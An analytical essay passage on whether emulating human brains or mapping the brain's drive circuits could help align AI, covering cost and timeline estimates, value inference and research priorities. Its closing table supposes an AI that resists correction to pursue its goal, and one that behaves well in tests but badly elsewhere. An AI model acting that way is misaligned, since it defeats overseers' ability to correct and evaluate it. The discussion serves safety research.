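The third step matters most, and Chen and Macosko's census of cell types gives it some support. If the cortex repeats the same few types of neuron, a researcher who understands one patch of it has a good start on the rest. The hypothalamus has a great many specialised types, so she would have to study it piece by piece. Models of the mouse brain so far cover only particular regions, such as Asimov Press's example of a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Nobody has an equally detailed working model of what makes a mouse care for its pups.

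A team could try to get the benefits of emulation without the risks of partial results. It might start with a mouse, since an emulated mouse is unlikely to take over the world. But somebody else could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it. The team might keep its methods secret, as Lisa Thiergart suggested at the 2023 workshop when she stressed the confidentiality of technical insights, but that would be hard for a project that needs a thousand or more people just to process the tissue. The team might instead leave out the brain's learning rules, but then the copied cook couldn't remember tonight's orders and would be little more useful than a language model.

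The team might also try to copy the brain without understanding it, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought possible. But tools that can scan and run a whole brain can also scan and run a piece of cortex, so the team's ignorance wouldn't stop others from using them that way.

There is money for this research. Flourish, a company developing AI inspired by the brain, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relays a Wired report. The company wants to build models that use much less electricity than large language models, and one of its neuroscientists has reportedly spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". By contrast, the two winning emulation projects at the 2023 workshop received $3,000 and $2,000.

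Flourish's funding makes it more likely that someone would exploit a partial emulation, but it doesn't show that doing so would work. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI, and one rough estimate from 2026 is that spending $100 million on emulation would make AGI arrive about a day sooner.

Some supporters of emulation add that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway and don't need the help. Critics reasonably reply that people who want an emulation to rescue humanity from dangerous AI usually assume a human brain can do something important that AI still can't. If they are right, a project that gets this ability into a computer will also make it available to AI companies. This reply is much weaker against someone who wants to copy a brain only for its motives and expects other machines to be just as clever.

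Hawkins would reject the last step of the argument, because he doesn't think a copied neocortex is dangerous by itself. But anyone who buys one will have to give it a goal.

### Mapping the circuits for drives

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably do more harm than good. But since 2023 he has argued that mapping connectomes is different. He is particularly enthusiastic about maps that include the hypothalamus and brainstem.

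He thinks the danger comes from learning how the cortex figures out things nobody has figured out before. Thousands of small studies already examine the cells and connections that repeat throughout the cortex, so a map of the whole brain would add little to what AI companies could already find out. He also doubts that anybody could exploit a map of the cortex without understanding it. By his account, even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in a chip.

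The steering subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups receive the right kinds of signal to produce compassion, so researchers would know where to look first, but it wouldn't reveal which group produces it.

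Byrnes also points out that people can build AGI without learning how human kindness works. They do have to work out how a machine learns, so somebody will probably publish the answer sooner or later. Research on what reward would make a machine kind therefore seems less likely than research on learning to speed up AGI, and less likely to happen unless someone sets out to do it.

Byrnes's critics object that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, so publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. They also suspect that research on reward is safe only because it avoids the hard part of the problem, how a mind's values hold up as it becomes more intelligent and changes itself. Byrnes answers that we don't demand a guarantee of stable values from the next generation of humans. We try to raise people with good dispositions and accept that they will make decisions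 we can't foresee. The critics reply that we have reason to trust the next generation because they are human, which wouldn't be true of a new kind of mind.

The critics' first worry might have a partial solution. A human hypothalamus occupies about 4 of the brain's roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. One estimate is that an improved microscope would take 16,000 years to scan the whole brain. At that rate, it would scan the hypothalamus in about 53 years. A project could scan several hypothalami without scanning the cortex. But these scans wouldn't follow connections beyond the hypothalamus, and Byrnes's account of sympathy depends on signals from the amygdala and other learning regions. Researchers would need to map at least some of those long connections to understand what a group of cells responds to.

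Even this would be slow. Byrnes hopes that work on methods today could lead to a basic human connectome by about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. Researchers would then have to interpret it.

### What a copy would cost, and when

A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the connections of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, thinks newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. These methods include swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes show finer detail, giving each neuron its own colour, and using AI to check the tracing.

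He is more cautious about emulations. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the cost could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

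Others have been much more hopeful. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and suggested that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More recent estimates for the microscopes alone reach about $4 billion. The field also has fewer than 500 people worldwide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and a sudden gift of a billion dollars wouldn't produce trained people to spend it.

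In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

If AGI comes first, it could speed up emulation, but some steps would still take months. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. One analysis from 2026 allows three to twelve months for working out how neurons change, two to four for testing the method on mice, and two to four for scanning a person. The total is seven to 20 months, if nothing serious goes wrong.

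The same analysis estimates that running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used to train AI models. It assumes that the emulation represents each neuron as five connected compartments, that synapses can change, and that the computer updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, to save work. A language model helped with much of the arithmetic, and the figures are rough.

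Memory matters more than speed. The computer needs constant access to the state of all the synapses, which takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that state would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The lower estimates therefore seem to assume that it can be stored more compactly.

At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. Running the copied cook for a six-hour Friday service would cost $240,000 for the chips alone.

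She also couldn't work much faster than the original. The computer has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second she experiences, and with 20,000 chips the calculations for one update take about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds. The limit seems to be about five times human speed. If so, a copy that lives through five and a half years in a weekend needs much better hardware or a much simpler model of the brain. Large populations of copies would have to wait too, since a thousand of them would use 20 million chips, half of the world's estimated stock at the end of 2026.

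Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate an emulation. The network could imitate a few seconds of the emulated person's behaviour well, but it might not capture how that person would change over a year.

### Whether to start from a person

These costs are part of a wider argument against relying on emulation for safety. If a designed AGI arrives first and does the same work for a small fraction of the price, few people will choose a copied person instead. Emulation would make a difference mainly if governments agreed to stop developing AI and kept to the agreement until an emulation was built. The 2026 analysis gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they would, a 10% chance that the world could agree on such a pause, for a combined chance of 1%. Both numbers are guesses, but tripling each still gives only 9%.

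Some supporters accept this and think emulation is the right thing to work on during a pause. Critics of partial emulation think that would defeat the purpose of the pause, because research into running a brain's learning algorithms on a computer is AGI research.

The analysis also questions whether a copied person would be a better starting point than a designed system. A copy with small errors might behave like someone who is drunk or insane. Making her much more intelligent would change her far more than those errors, and nobody knows how to predict how that would affect her values. Developers can at least choose how a designed system learns, and by then they will have spent years testing and inspecting such systems.

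This comparison is a little unfair to emulation. Engineers could record every simulated neuron in the cook's copy, just as they can record every number inside a language model, but in both cases they would still have to work out what the recording meant. More importantly, people have long experience of human motives and none of a superintelligent machine's. If developers learn to give designed systems reliable motives, a copied person will seem like an expensive and risky alternative. Otherwise, her being human may be a great advantage, provided that the copy is good and her motives survive conditions no person has faced.

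A copy could also simply serve as an example of human values for other machines to learn from. But people can already ask the living cook what she thinks, and language models have learned a lot about human values from text. A copy would be most useful for finding out what she would think after many years of reflection, though by then errors in the copying would have had the most time to build up.

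### Brains as evidence about values

Researchers can study brains to learn about human values without copying anybody. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed simulating simple animals, such as worms, flies and zebrafish, to learn about designing AI, and in parallel basing the goals of AI systems on findings about motivation from psychology and neuroscience. Sarma and Hay had earlier suggested that human values combine motives we share with other mammals, the human ability to think, and thousands of years of culture.

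This could help with a problem that behaviour alone can't solve. Suppose an AI watches the cook scrub the ovens until two in the morning and tries to work out what she wants. She may want clean ovens and be good at getting what she wants. Or she may hate clean ovens and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. If *R* is what she wants and *p* is the way she turns wants into actions, then

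p(R) = (−p)(−R)

where −*p* is a planner that always picks the worst option by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that the AI can't rule out such explanations by watching for longer, or even by preferring simpler explanations. It needs some other assumption about how people work. Evidence about which circuits evaluate outcomes, and how other circuits use the result, could supply one.

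But the evidence would mostly concern drives. When the cook is fasting, her hypothalamus would signal that she needs food. An AI that took this as the best evidence of what she wanted would keep bringing her soup, so it would still need to ask her.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a wider range of ideas, including training AI systems on brain recordings, working out what the brain learns to optimise, and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI. Training on brain recordings has had some success in vision. Li and colleagues (2019) trained an image-recognition network to treat pictures as similar when they produced similar activity in the visual cortex of mice. The network then coped better with noise and with small changes designed to fool it. This is encouraging, but making a network's vision more like a mouse's is still far from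 giving an AI human motivations.

Much of the most impressive work since then has also been about vision. In 2025, a large consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, and a related group published a model that predicts how neurons there respond to new videos. Both add to knowledge of the cortex, the part of the brain that critics of emulation would prefer people to learn about last.

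Asterisk argues for studying the brain's steering circuits. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to build a learning system and correct its errors, but have paid much less attention to what it should learn from. It suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

One such comparison is between prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and meadow voles, which usually don't. In 2004, Lim and colleagues gave male meadow voles extra receptors for the hormone vasopressin in one part of the forebrain, and the males became more attached to their partners. But when Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles without working receptors for oxytocin, another hormone that researchers had thought essential to pairing, the voles still formed pairs. Brains seem to have more than one way to produce attachment, so engineers who copied only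 the best-known one could easily leave out others that matter.

Asterisk predicts that testing Byrnes's theory properly would take very large mapping projects and more than a few years. It also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

### Leaving brains aside

One simple argument for ignoring brains altogether is that language models already exist and people use them for important work. A researcher with an idea for making a model more honest can test it this week, while one studying how pride works in the hypothalamus may wait decades for the data. Asterisk concedes that Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models can become generally intelligent without continual learning or a more brain-like design.

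Byrnes expects AGI to be a different kind of system from today's models, one that keeps learning from reward for as long as it runs. If he is right, methods for training today's models may not work on it. But some of what researchers learn about testing a system, limiting what it can do and looking inside it should still be useful. That knowledge would also help a team trying to find out whether its copied cook still cared about her customers.

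Putting everything into one programme would be a mistake, because nobody knows which kind of AGI will come first. Given the dates, aligning present systems seems the most urgent. It is reasonable to spend a smaller amount on research into social instincts, especially research on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The case for trying to copy a whole person is much weaker, unless governments first agree to a long pause in AI development and can keep partial results from AI companies.

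| Programme | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate a whole person | A good enough copy keeps her motives, and researchers can finish one before AGI arrives or during a long pause | Others use the partial results to build AI without human motives; the copy comes too late, or slowly changes into someone else |
| Build a cortex-like tool | A learner without human drives can be capable, and its builders can give it goals that stay safe | It is useless until someone adds a goal, and then resists correction in order to achieve that goal |
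| Learn how social instincts work and reproduce them | AGI learns from reward as brains do, and researchers can identify the circuits behind kindness and make them work in a machine | The research takes too long; builders leave the instincts out, or reproduce sympathy for friends along with cruelty to enemies |
| Leave brains aside and align present AI | AGI develops from present systems, or the methods carry over to whatever replaces them | A system behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere; a new design makes the methods obsolete |
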